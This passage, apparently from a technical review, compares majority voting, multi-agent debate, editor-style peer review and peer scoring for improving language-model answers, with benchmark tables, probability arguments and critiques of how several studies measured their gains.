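| Model and dataset | One answer | Vote | Debate | Confidence-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MATH-500 | 80.0% (700) | 86.4% (5,200) | 74.8% (11,800) | 87.2% (1,100) |
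| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GSM-Symbolic | 88.4% (400) | 91.2% (2,600) | 88.6% (5,600) | 93.4% (400) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, MATH-500 | 73.0% (1,000) | 73.8% (7,300) | 73.8% (16,100) | 74.2% (1,800) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, MATH level 5 | 79.8% (1,600) | 84.7% (11,700) | 86.4% (29,100) | 86.6% (2,600) |

In these four tests, the method used 15–25% as many tokens as the vote and 7–11% as many as the debate, and was at least as accurate. The lead in accuracy is less certain than the reduction in tokens, since 0.8 points on MATH-500 is four questions. The scores for GPT-4.1-mini are also odd, because it did better on the hardest problems than on a set of mixed difficulty. The grading program may have misread some of its MATH-500 answers.

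Confidence, like agreement, misses some wrong answers. When the least certain token in the leader's answer had a probability of at least 0.99, the answer was right 85.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% when that probability was below 0.5. Low confidence is a good reason to ask for help, but about one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong, and a rule based on confidence sends few of those to a reviewer.

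Yoa and colleagues also ran the whole procedure five times per question with Gemini on MATH-500 and took a vote. This scored 88.0% using 5,400 tokens, while the plain vote scored 86.4% using 5,200. The comparison is fair because the token counts are close, but the difference is only eight questions out of 500.

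## Majority voting: how much of the gain is it?

To judge what the reviews add to Xu and colleagues' protocol, we need to estimate what its final vote would have achieved without them.

### Why a vote beats one agent

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if all three agents are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.$$

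The vote adds 8.4 points without making any agent better at the problem. The majority is right 83.7% of the time with five agents and 90.1% with nine. This is an example of the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. If voters err independently, the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and almost certainly wrong when each is more likely to be wrong.

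A model that averages 70% on a benchmark can be much more likely to answer some questions correctly than others. The table shows what a majority vote among three copies of a model would score in three cases, assuming every question has two possible answers.

| How often one copy is right | Average of one copy | Vote among three |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time on every question | 70% | 78.4% |
| 90% on half the questions, 50% on the rest | 70% | 73.6% |
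| 100% on half the questions, 40% on the rest | 70% | 67.6% |

In the last case, the majority vote scores lower than a single copy. Uneven difficulty is one reason copies of a model make correlated errors.

Drawing more answers doesn't help if the most common one is wrong. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, drew 128 answers from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, to each of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro. They split the answers to each question into 16 groups of eight and took the most common answer in each group. The majority answer across the groups was right on 40.7% of questions. At least one group's answer was right on 44.7%, so even perfect selection among the groups' answers would have added only 4 points.

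Sakai and colleagues recovered some of those 4 points by letting groups delegate their votes. A group whose eight answers mostly agree keeps most of its weight on its own choice. A divided group passes most of its weight to other groups whose written reasoning resembles its own. On one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one, but enough weight moved to the six for the right answer to win. Delegation scored 42.2% overall. When delegation and majority voting gave different answers and one was right, delegation was right 366 times and majority voting 185 times. Delegation doesn't need an answer key. However, the test used only one model, at an unusually high temperature.

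### Dividing up the gains of the original protocol

The results of Xu and colleagues can be used to roughly split peer review's gain over a single agent into two parts. The part due to voting alone is the majority vote's score minus the single agent's, and the part left for the reviews is peer review's score minus the majority vote's. The table gives both in percentage points.

| Dataset | Gain from the vote | Further gain with peer review | Vote's share of the total |
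|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.5 | 1.4 | 82% |
| SVAMP | 2.5 | 3.8 | 40% |
| AQuA | 3.9 | 3.2 | 56% |
| MultiArith | 1.4 | 0.2 | 88% |
| AddSub | 2.1 | 0.5 | 81% |
| SingleEq | 1.6 | 0.6 | 73% |
| ARC-c | 1.5 | 0.8 | 66% |
| StrategyQA | 2.1 | 1.6 | 56% |
| Colored Objects | 4.3 | 2.8 | 60% |
| Penguins | 2.5 | 6.2 | 29% |

On average, majority voting accounts for 2.8 of the 4.9 points gained, and it accounts for more than half of the gain on eight of the ten datasets. Its share is about 6.5 of 7.9 points on GSM8K and about 2.5 of 6.3 on SVAMP. The largest gain beyond voting, on Penguins, is nine questions out of 146.

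This subtraction assumes that the peer-review team would have matched the vote's score if it had stopped after its drafts. The vote is reported as a separate method, so its answers may not be the drafts that the reviewers read. If the vote used more than three answers per question, the table overstates how much of the gain comes from voting.

Subtracting the majority vote's gain also means attributing the rest of the gain to the reviews, although each agent also got a second attempt and saw its peers' solutions. A cleaner test would be to take the vote twice in the same run, once on the agents' first answers and once on their last.

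### Debate against a vote on the first answers

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this kind of comparison for debate in *Debate or Vote*. They ran five copies of Qwen2.5 7B, and separately five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, on seven sets of questions covering arithmetic, GSM8K, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common sense, and which of two chatbot responses people had preferred. In full debate, every agent read every other agent's answer. In sparse debate, each agent read only some of the others' answers, and in centralized debate, one agent combined the answers in each round. The table gives average accuracy over the seven sets.

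| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Full debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Full debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Sparse debate, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Centralized debate, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The majority vote beat every form of debate on average, even though it used only five responses per question and a two-round debate used 15. Longer debates mostly did worse.

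With Qwen, the vote's lead depends on a single dataset of 100 arithmetic problems, where the vote scored 99% and full debate scored 76%. On the other six datasets together, the two methods tie at about 73%. With Llama, the vote stays about 2 points ahead of the best form of debate even without the arithmetic problems.

Whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how a program extracts the agents' answers. When Choi and colleagues told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, Qwen scored 87.1% alone, 88.7% with debate and 94.0% with a vote on GSM8K. With the extraction method from Du and colleagues' 2023 study, the scores were 66.2%, 75.3% and 67.0%. The older method marks some correct answers wrong because it can't find them in the text. Part of debate's early success may therefore have come from answers that were easier to extract, not from better reasoning.

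The researchers repeated the comparison with three GPT-4 agents on four of the datasets. Debate and voting scored within about a point of each other, except on the chatbot preferences, where the vote led by slightly more after three rounds. They also gave Qwen agents different roles. Debate then beat the vote on the medical questions by 84.2% to 82.4%, a lead of five questions, but on GSM8K the vote beat the best form of debate by 93.7% to 89.0%.

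### Two theorems about voting and debate

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model. Its voting theorem covers *N* agents choosing independently among *K* options. Let Δ be the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. If $N > K/\Delta^2$, then

$$P(\text{vote is wrong}) \le e^{-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}\, - 1\right)^2}.$$

If the right answer is more likely than any other single answer, a large enough vote will almost certainly select it, even if each agent is right much less than half the time.

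"Large enough" can be very large. With four options and a lead of 10 percentage points, the theorem guarantees nothing until the team has more than 400 agents. With four options and five agents, it applies only if the lead exceeds 89 points. Choi and colleagues add a version for agents that are right more than half the time, which works for any team size:

$$P(\text{vote is right}) \ge 1 - e^{-2N(p - 1/2)^2},$$

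where *p* is each agent's probability of being right. For three agents at 70% it guarantees only 21%, while the exact figure is 78.4%. The theorems therefore explain why voting helps, but the direct calculation is a much better guide to how much a small team gains.

The second theorem is about debate. In the model, an agent has a positive weight for each possible answer and gives each answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After reading a round of answers, including its own, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it.

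Suppose three identical agents answer a question with two possible answers. Each agent starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 3/5. If *c* of the three agents give the right answer, every agent's new probability of answering correctly is (3 + *c*)/8.

| Right answers in the round | Probability of this happening | New probability of answering correctly |
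|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 75.0% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the middle one, is exactly 60%. Debate has made the agents more accurate in some runs and less accurate in others, but on average it has changed nothing. If $p_t$ is an agent's probability of answering correctly after round *t*, then

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t \mid \text{earlier rounds}] = p_{t-1}.$$

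Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. One example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which can rise or fall in each round but stays the same on average.

The theorem is about the average agent, but in the example the exchange also makes the vote slightly less accurate. A vote among the three agents is right 64.8% of the time before the exchange and 64.2% after it. The average agent is as accurate as before, but the agents now tend to be wrong together, so fewer of their mistakes are independent and cancel out in the vote.

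The proof requires each agent's probability of being right to equal the average for the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. Agents arranged in a line, each reading only its neighbors, can violate it after one round, and so can a team of different models.

### What counting leaves out

The agents in the model only count answers, so an unsupported guess moves an agent as far as a complete proof does. The result changes if good arguments tend to be more persuasive than bad ones. Suppose that in the example each right answer adds 1.5 to its weight, because it comes with a sound explanation, while each wrong answer still adds 1. The average probability of answering correctly then rises from 60% to 63.5% in one round.

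Written reviews could have this effect, since a reviewer can point to the line where a solution goes wrong. They could also have the opposite effect if a fluent but mistaken review is as persuasive as a sound one. The theorem assumes that neither effect occurs, so it can't be used to determine which one does. Choi and colleagues suggest extending the model to open-ended questions by replacing the count with a measure of how similar the agents' texts are, but this would still measure agreement rather than the quality of an argument.

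The data fit the theorem only in part. In a direct test on the formal-logic questions, the researchers reran the next round of a sparse debate five times and compared its average accuracy with the accuracy before it. The two differed by only 0.5 to 2.3 points in six comparisons, which fits the theorem well. In full debates, average accuracy on most datasets was also nearly flat after the first recorded round. But on formal logic, the accuracy of Qwen's agents fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds. On arithmetic, they averaged 81% alone and 54% in the first round of debate that the study lists. If the theorem held, losses that large shouldn't occur. The cause is unclear, though some agents may have reached the 512-token response limit before stating an answer.

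Choi and colleagues also tried to steer debate toward correct answers. When they used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers, Qwen's average after five rounds of full debate rose from about 71% to 82.9%. They also tested two rules that need no answer key and rely on the majority's answer instead. Under one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the majority's. Under the other, it adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both rules improve debate mainly by making it more like voting, and after two rounds both averaged about 76%, just below the 76.9% from a vote on the first answers.

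### A theorem in favor of debate

A different 2025 analysis, by Hu and colleagues (not the team that tested when to skip a debate), reaches the opposite conclusion. As Yoa and colleagues summarize it, every response reflects some hidden concept θ, such as a particular reading of the question. An agent that reads its peers' responses $z_1, \dots, z_n$ to a question *x* updates its belief about the concept by Bayes' rule:

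$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta).$$

The egg problem can be read to mean that the first basket holds 10 eggs or that both baskets hold 10 between them. Suppose an agent starts out undecided. Two peers give confused solutions, each twice as likely under the wrong reading as under the right one. A third quotes the question and gives a solution that is ten times as likely under the right reading. The odds in favor of the right reading are then 10 / (2 × 2) = 2.5 to 1, or a probability of 71%. The clear solution outweighs the two confused ones, whereas a vote among the three peers would count them equally and choose the wrong answer by two to one.

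The analysis has two main conditions. Once the concept is fixed, a response must not depend on the question or on anything said earlier in the debate. At least one first response must also fit the true concept better than it fits any other. Hu and colleagues prove that such a response makes the next round more accurate than it would be without one. Under further technical conditions, the debate's final answer is more likely to be right than a vote on the first answers.

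Yoa and colleagues reconcile the two analyses by arguing that debate is neutral among interchangeable agents but helps when one agent has a clearly informative response. However, a right answer also helps the next round in the counting model, where each agent has a 50% chance of answering correctly if one of the three previous answers was right and a 37.5% chance if none was. A good response can therefore improve the next round even if debate has no effect on average. The reconciliation leaves out an important difference between the analyses, which is whether agents can tell an informative response from an uninformative one. That depends on the model and the task.

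The theorem compares debate with a vote on the first answers, so even if the conditions hold, it doesn't show that debate beats a vote on as many answers as the debate generates.

### Twenty-three models with equal numbers of answers

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* compares three-agent, three-round debates with majority votes among nine answers from the same model. It tests 23 open models from eleven developers, ranging from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters, on four sets of 100 questions each. In some debates, each agent played a role, or persona.

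| Dataset | One agent | Debate with personas | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 90.0% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 88.5% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 75.2% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonSenseQA | 72.6% | 73.9% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 81.9% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Debate clearly beat a single agent on every dataset except arithmetic, where most models were already near 100%. It never clearly beat majority voting. On three datasets the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and on CommonSenseQA majority voting was 2.3 points better (*p* = 0.011).

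Debate also took 1.6 times as long. It used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, so a vote using the same number of tokens could have included about 30 answers per question.

Debate did correct mistakes. Agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. In a separate test with ten mixed teams, average accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after one, then stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% for up to five rounds. But the first exchange also doubled the number of responses, and using the same number of independent responses raised accuracy at least as much.

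The models also wrote short biographies of 40 computer scientists, and other models checked the claims against reference articles. Of the claims the judges could check, 55.6% were correct after debate and 64.6% in the control. This comparison is less useful than the others because the control pooled claims from nine separate biographies instead of producing one finished text.

### Personas and mixed teams

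Many systems give agents different roles to make their answers more varied. The study used 50 extreme personas, including a pirate captain and a Zen master who speaks in riddles. For each model, it measured how similar the persona descriptions were in the model's internal representation, and formed teams of three that ranged from near-duplicates to the most different personas.

Every kind of team did worse on average than debate without personas. Teams with the most different personas scored 2.7 points lower on GSM8K and 4.4 lower on CommonSenseQA, while teams with the most similar personas scored 4.3 and 7.3 points lower. So playing a role at all caused the drop, and variety among the roles reduced it slightly. The researchers think that keeping up a role uses capacity that a small model needs for the problem. Consistent with this, the drop was smaller for more capable models, and the length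 of the description explained less than 9% of the variation between personas.

The study also compared debate with voting in 80 teams of three different models. Each vote was among nine answers, three from each member. Debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4%, a difference of 1.0 points (95% interval 0.5 to 1.6). On a second set of problems, the vote led by 0.9 points. Weighting each model's votes by its accuracy alone increased the lead to about 1.4 points. The weights came from the first set of problems but worked equally well on the second, so the improvement wasn't just from fitting them to known results.

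Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. On knowledge questions, some teams of weak and middling models beat their best member by 10 points or more through debate. In those cases, debate improved on the best member by 13.5 points on average, but a vote among the same members improved on it by 16.4.

### Two errors that changed the comparison

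In the first version of the results, debate scored 1.84 points lower than voting in one of the main comparisons. A technical fault caused most of that gap. A debate's transcript grows every round, and for five models that write very long chains of thought, it filled the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. The agents returned empty answers, which the scoring program marked as wrong. With seven Qwen3.5 27B agents, at least 93% of the final responses on several tasks were empty. After the researchers reran the affected tests with a larger window, the gap shrank to 0.06 points.

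Another error favored debate on GPQA, the hardest set of questions, where debate at first led majority voting by 3.2 points. The software limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 tokens of thinking instead of 40,960. Independent attempts often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, whereas debaters could finish sooner by building on their peers' work. With the full limit, debate scored 54.3%, majority voting 54.9% and a single agent 49.1%.

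Similar faults may remain in the MMLU-Pro results, a smaller part of the study. Majority voting beat debate there by 2.0 points on average, but Qwen3.5 27B scored 78% alone and only 53% in debate, a drop that looks more like missing answers than bad reasoning. A published gap of 1 or 2 points between debate and voting means little unless the researchers checked for empty and cut-off responses.

### From small models to the strongest ones

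The study used small models because debate and voting have no room to improve on a model that already solves almost every question. For models of this size, the evidence is strong that most of debate's gain over a single agent comes from the extra answers. The evidence is weaker for the best current models, which may be better at judging whether a peer's argument is sound.

There is weak evidence in both directions. When the 80 mixed teams were grouped by the strength of their members, debate did worst in teams with weak members and beat the vote by 0.4 points in teams with only strong ones. That is one favorable result among ten groups, so it could be chance. Even the strong members were small by current standards. In Ji's tests, three GPT-5.5 agents judging whether evidence supported a claim did not consistently beat a single agent. Yang and colleagues found that on hard mathematics, open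 discussion among copies of gpt-oss-120b did much better than one agent with retries, but they didn't compare it with a vote that used as many tokens.

Experiments with stronger models also need a control, since those models can use the extra computation for independent attempts too. Based on the results of Choi and colleagues and *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, exchanging solutions probably adds little to a vote among small models, but neither study tested separate written reviews.

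### When the minority is right

A majority vote discards a right answer when most agents agree on a wrong one. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) counted how often this happens. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, debated for two rounds and voted. The final vote was two to one on 686 questions (39.1%), and the lone agent was right on 175 of those. The vote was correct on 74.3% of all questions. Choosing the lone agent's answer on only those 175 would have raised this to 84.3%.

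Those 10 points are hard to recover because the majority was right more often than the lone agent. Always siding with the lone agent would have lowered accuracy by 19 points. When GPT-4o read the debates and decided which side to believe, it corrected 70 answers but made 94 correct ones wrong, and accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

He and colleagues instead trained a small statistical program on 22 features of each debate, including whether the lone agent kept its answer throughout, how often each side endorsed the other's reasoning, and GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments. The program overturned 48 votes, which corrected 39 answers and made 9 correct ones wrong, for a gain of 1.7 points. More than a third of the net gain came from GSM8K, where all 11 changes were right. In mathematics, a lone agent can point to a specific mistake in the majority's calculation.

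Even this gain is probably an overestimate. The program overturns a vote only when its confidence exceeds a cut-off. For each benchmark, the researchers chose the cut-off that scored best on the same questions they used for the final score. A very high cut-off leaves almost every vote unchanged, so choosing the best cut-off was nearly certain to avoid a loss on any benchmark. With a single cut-off for all six benchmarks, also chosen after seeing the results, the gain was 1.1 points.

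The 10-point ceiling may not apply to ordinary questions either. The vote got only 70.8% of the GSM8K questions right, while three copies of GPT-4o-mini scored about 94% in the debates run by Wynn and colleagues, so the sample was probably harder than the full benchmark, with more room for a minority to be right. But He and colleagues took their vote after the debate, so the 175 questions leave out any where an agent started with the right answer but no agent gave it at the end.

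## Meta-reviewers and peer scores in place of a vote

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) points out that a majority vote does not work for a team of two or for free-form answers. Two essays or proofs almost never match, so each would get one vote.

One workaround is to keep the text that most resembles all the others. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!*, tested this with four small open models on AlpacaEval's open-ended instructions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The most typical response won 22.1% of the time, while those from Qwen2.5 7B, the best of the four models, won 27.6%. The other three models won only 7% to 15% of the time on their own, so the typical response was often poor.

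A team can instead let an editor accept or reject an answer after reading its reviews, or have the agents score one another's answers and keep the highest-scoring one.

### One author, several reviewers and an editor

In MARS, the system of Wang and colleagues, a single author agent writes out its reasoning and an answer, which several reviewers read independently. Each reviewer returns a verdict of right or wrong, a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and its reasons. A meta-reviewer then reads the question, the solution and all the reviews, and is instructed to think for itself as well as weigh the reviews.

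If the meta-reviewer accepts the solution, the author's first answer is final. If it rejects the solution, it sends the author its reasons and suggestions. The author never sees the individual reviews, because Wang and colleagues wanted to spare it the work of reconciling them. The author revises its answer only if it strongly agrees with the meta-reviewer, and otherwise repeats the answer.

With two reviewers, an accepted answer takes four calls to the model, and an answer revised once takes five. Reviewers don't read one another's work, so each extra reviewer adds only one call per round. In the original protocol, five agents that all review one another need 30 calls.

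In one example, the first dog weighs 10 pounds and the second weighs twice as much. A third dog weighs a quarter as much as the second, and a fourth weighs 44 times as much as the third. The author correctly works out that the fourth dog weighs 22 times as much as the first, but then sets the fourth dog's weight to 10 pounds and gives that as its answer. One reviewer notices that this changes the first dog's weight, which the problem gives. The other rejects the answer but says only that the calculations contain errors. The meta-reviewer tells the author to recalculate from the correct weight, and the author answers 220.

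A meta-reviewer can also settle a dispute when a vote would tie. On a physics question about three particles, the author and the two reviewers each favored a different option. One reviewer had derived its answer, while the other had mostly asserted its own. The meta-reviewer sided with the derivation, which was correct.

### MARS against debate and voting

Wang and colleagues tested MARS with five models on GPQA, MMLU and GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o-mini, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets.

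| Method | GPQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 43.33 (677) | 81.67 (357) | 96.00 (384) |
| Self-consistency | 40.67 (2,910) | 85.00 (1,515) | 97.00 (1,548) |
| Debate | 47.50 (17,083) | 85.33 (8,338) | 97.67 (7,440) |
| MARS | 48.33 (7,903) | 85.67 (4,210) | 98.00 (3,389) |

Across all five models, MARS scored higher than debate in 12 of 15 comparisons and usually used about half as many tokens. Most of the leads in accuracy were tiny, and the average was 0.7 points. Each score averages three runs of 100 questions, so its standard error on GPQA is nearly 3 points. MARS therefore appears to have been about as accurate as debate while using far fewer tokens.

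It lost clearly in two cases. With GPT-3.5, it scored 75.67% on GSM8K, compared with 79.00% for debate and 77.00% for self-consistency. With Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, it scored 44.00% on GPQA, compared with 47.00% for debate.

The comparison with voting is less fair. MARS beat self-consistency in 14 of 15 cases, by an average of 2 points, but it used roughly two to three times as many tokens. Judging by the token counts, each vote was among about four answers, and the tokens MARS used would have been enough for between 8 and 13. The gap was widest on GPQA with GPT-4o-mini, but partly because the vote there, oddly, scored lower than a single answer.

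These results have another problem as evidence for editors. Each reviewer is prompted to work through the options, select one, and vote "right" if its choice matches the author's, so on multiple-choice questions the verdicts are close to votes. The meta-reviewer also recommends an answer of its own. All three benchmarks have answers that a program can count, so the experiment provides little evidence about essays or proofs, where an editor is most needed. Qiu and Gill's test, in which MARS solved a few more programming problems than a single attempt, is closer to that case.

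### When the editor is wrong

In MARS, the author revises its answer only after a rejection, so review can raise or lower accuracy only in those cases. Wang and colleagues warn that a mistaken rejection can lead an author to abandon a right answer. Their prompt tells the author to insist on its answer if it disagrees, but they acknowledge that this doesn't always work. They report final accuracy but not how often revision corrected a wrong answer or replaced a right one with a wrong one, so the size of the problem is unknown.

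Wang and colleagues experimented with reviewer personalities, telling some reviewers to be conservative and object only to errors that change the answer, and others to be aggressive and object to any unsupported step. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, including all ten on GPQA and GSM8K. When the researchers read the reviews, they found that aggressive reviewers often raised needless objections to correct answers, which confused the meta-reviewer.

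A strong editor doesn't make up for a weak author either. GPT-3.5 scored 31.00% on GPQA alone and 39.00% as the author when Mixtral 8x22B filled every other role, which is still less than the 41.33% Mixtral scored by answering once. With Mixtral as the author and GPT-3.5 in the other roles, the score was 46.40%, slightly above the 44.00% for an all-Mixtral team, but that difference is small enough to be luck.

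### Keeping the answer that peers rate highest

Peer scoring needs no editor or revision. *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (Zhan, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested it on medical questions with five open models (DeepSeek-LLM 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b). Each model wrote out its reasoning and an answer. Every model then scored every solution, including its own, from 0 to 5 without seeing the answer key. A score of 4 or 5 meant a correct answer with sound reasoning, 3 a correct answer with minor flaws, and anything lower a wrong answer or serious problems in the reasoning. The solution with the highest average score became the team's answer.

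The questions came from the US medical licensing examination (MedQA, 1,273 questions), Spanish health-care examinations (HeadQA, 244) and research abstracts (PubMedQA, 500). Zhan and colleagues tried every possible team of two to five models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | MedQA | HeadQA | PubMedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b alone | 79.0 | 83.6 | 70.6 | 77.7 |
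| Vote, all five models | 71.9 | 81.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| Vote, best team | 78.3 | 84.4 | 73.6 | 78.8 |
| Peer scores, all five models | 81.7 | 85.2 | 77.4 | 81.4 |
| Peer scores, best team | 82.7 | 85.7 | 77.6 | 82.0 |

The rows for the best teams overstate how well both methods work, because the researchers chose those teams by comparing scores on the test questions. The five-model team was not chosen this way. It beat gpt-oss-20b, the best single model on average, by 3.7 points. The lead is most convincing on MedQA, where it is 34 questions, compared with only four on HeadQA.

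Peer scoring also coped better than voting with a weak member. DeepSeek averaged 43.7% alone. Adding it to the team of Llama, Phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b lowered the vote from 78.8% to 76.1%, but raised peer scoring from 81.6% to 82.0%. Zhan and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek, as a judge, penalized flaws that the stronger models overlooked. The rise amounts to four questions out of 2,017, so it is safer to say that DeepSeek did no harm. Under peer scoring, a weak model's wrong answer can get a low score instead of counting as a vote.

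The full team's 6-point lead over voting is harder to interpret because the voting results look wrong. Zhan and colleagues write that when a vote was tied, the first answer won. A vote between two models should then score exactly what the first model scores alone, since every disagreement is a tie. But on PubMedQA, Llama alone scored 75.4% and gpt-oss-20b alone scored 70.6%, while a vote between them scored 67.2%. The voting procedure must differ from the description, and a correct vote might have scored higher.

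Peer review also takes more calls than the vote, 30 (five solutions and 25 reviews) compared with five. Reviews are shorter than solutions, so it probably uses less than six times as much compute. But the study didn't test the obvious alternative, a vote among many answers from gpt-oss-20b.

Agents can also use peer review to choose a method and still vote on the answer. In *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Quamar, Tastan and colleagues, 2026), agents start with different instructions, such as to reason like a physicist or a mathematician. The system uses agreement between answers and a round of mutual review to identify the most promising agent, and the others add its approach to their own instructions. A weighted vote then decides the answer. With a very small Qwen model, the system averaged 58.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 53.6% for a single answer, but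 the main comparison doesn't include a plain vote.

### Scoring answers that nobody can count

Chen and colleagues used peer scores on the AlpacaEval instructions, where voting is impossible. All four models scored all four responses to each instruction, and the response with the highest average score was chosen. The chosen responses won 30.4% of their comparisons with the reference answers, 2.8 percentage points more than Qwen2.5 7B's responses alone and 8.3 points more than the most typical responses.

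The method also beat the best single model on three benchmarks with definite answers, by 1.6 points on trivia, 1.2 on GSM8K and 0.2 on harder mathematics. These gains are modest, but the scores let the team benefit from different models' strengths without anyone knowing in advance which model to trust. Llama was the strongest on trivia and Qwen2.5 on the other two.

A single judge did nearly as well as all four. Using Llama alone to score all the responses gave an average of 66.4% across the four datasets, compared with 67.4% for the four judges together. Qwen2.5 was the best at solving the problems but the second-best judge.

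Chen and colleagues also tried weighting the judges. Their program estimates how often each judge gives score *n* to a response that deserves score *m*. Because it has no answer key, it infers the true scores from its current estimates of these rates, uses those scores to update the rates, and repeats until both settle. A judge that gives every response the same score ends up with little influence. Weighting raised the average from 67.4% to 67.8%.

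### What model judges get wrong

A model that scores one response at a time has nothing to compare it with and tends to give the same score repeatedly. If it sees several responses together, it tends to prefer the first or last one. Chen and colleagues addressed both problems by shuffling the responses and showing them to each judge in overlapping groups of three, once in each order. Each judge therefore scores every response six times, and the average is used.

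On 200 questions from each dataset, this raised average accuracy from 59.7% to 66.8%, a far larger gain than from adding judges. It also took about four times as much computing time. Qwen2.5 alone scored 62.7% on the full datasets, so peer scores collected one response at a time may well be worse than no peer scores.

Judges may also favor their own work. Many systems hide authors' names, which prevents a judge from rewarding a famous one, but the judges in *Verification Mirage* were lenient with their own errors even without names.

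Averaging dilutes this preference. If one of five judges adds a point to its own answer, that answer's average rises by only 0.2. If all five add a point to their own answers, the ranking doesn't change.

The more obvious remedy, ignoring each model's score for its own answer, can favor models that score harshly. Suppose three models score one another's answers and their own. Model A gives every answer a 2, while B and C give every answer a 4, so the scores contain no information about quality. With all scores counted, every answer averages 3.33. Without the self-scores, A's answer averages 4 and the other two average 3. A wins every time because its answer is the only one not lowered by A's scores. Subtracting each model's average score from the scores it gives, before removing the self-scores, would prevent this.

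When Zhan and colleagues left out self-scores, accuracy fell in 13 of the 15 teams they report. Accuracy changed by at most half a point in teams that included gpt-oss-20b, but fell by 0.9 to 3.2 points in the four teams without it. One possible cause is uneven strictness among the judges, and another is that each answer had one judge fewer.

Model judges also tend to favor longer answers, and averaging their scores can't remove a preference they all share. In the AlpacaEval result, a model, GPT-4o-mini, also decided which responses were better. If it and the peers both favor long answers, choosing long answers would raise the score without making the answers any better, so ratings from people would be a stronger test.

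### Councils and second drafts in use

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released LLM Council, a small program that puts a user's question to several companies' models. According to his description, quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025), the models review and rank one another's answers, and a "Chairman" model then produces the final response. Because the chairman writes a new answer instead of choosing one, it can combine the best parts of several answers, but it can also introduce a mistake that no reviewer has seen. Karpathy's description includes no measurement of accuracy.

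Medical researchers have since adapted the code. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), four models each propose a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan for an eye patient. They then rank the anonymized proposals, and a chair combines them. A program could not choose a treatment plan by counting matching answers. In each council, the chair was the model that ranked highest on a public leaderboard, so the most informative baseline would be several attempts by that model alone.

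Microsoft sells a simpler arrangement called Critique as part of Researcher, a tool in Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches for information and writes reports. According to Microsoft's help page, a GPT model writes the report and Claude reviews it, checking the sources, looking for gaps and requiring a citation for every key claim. Claude then writes the improved report itself, so the GPT model has no chance to reject its advice, whether good or bad.

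*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a post by a Microsoft employee (gauravanand, 2026), gives results on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks drawn from real use. GPT-5.2 graded each report against a list of criteria written for that task, and the scores are averages of five runs. Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than the best system in the benchmark's original paper, a Perplexity product running on Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is between two whole products, so it can't isolate the effect of review.

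The comparison with Researcher using a single model is more useful. Critique raised the scores for breadth and depth by 3.33 points, presentation by 3.04 and factual accuracy by 2.58. The improvement was statistically significant in eight of ten subject areas, all except academic questions and searches for one obscure fact.

A second pass therefore seems to improve these reports, but it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from using a different model. Critique uses more computation than a single draft, and the published comparison does not include GPT revising its own report, or writing two and keeping the better one. Claude may also be better than GPT at this kind of writing.

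Researcher has another mode, Council, in which a GPT model and a Claude model each write a complete report. A third model summarizes where the two reports agree, where they differ and what appears in only one of them. Council leaves the final choice to the user. Microsoft's post gives no scores for it.

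## Agents that review whole research papers

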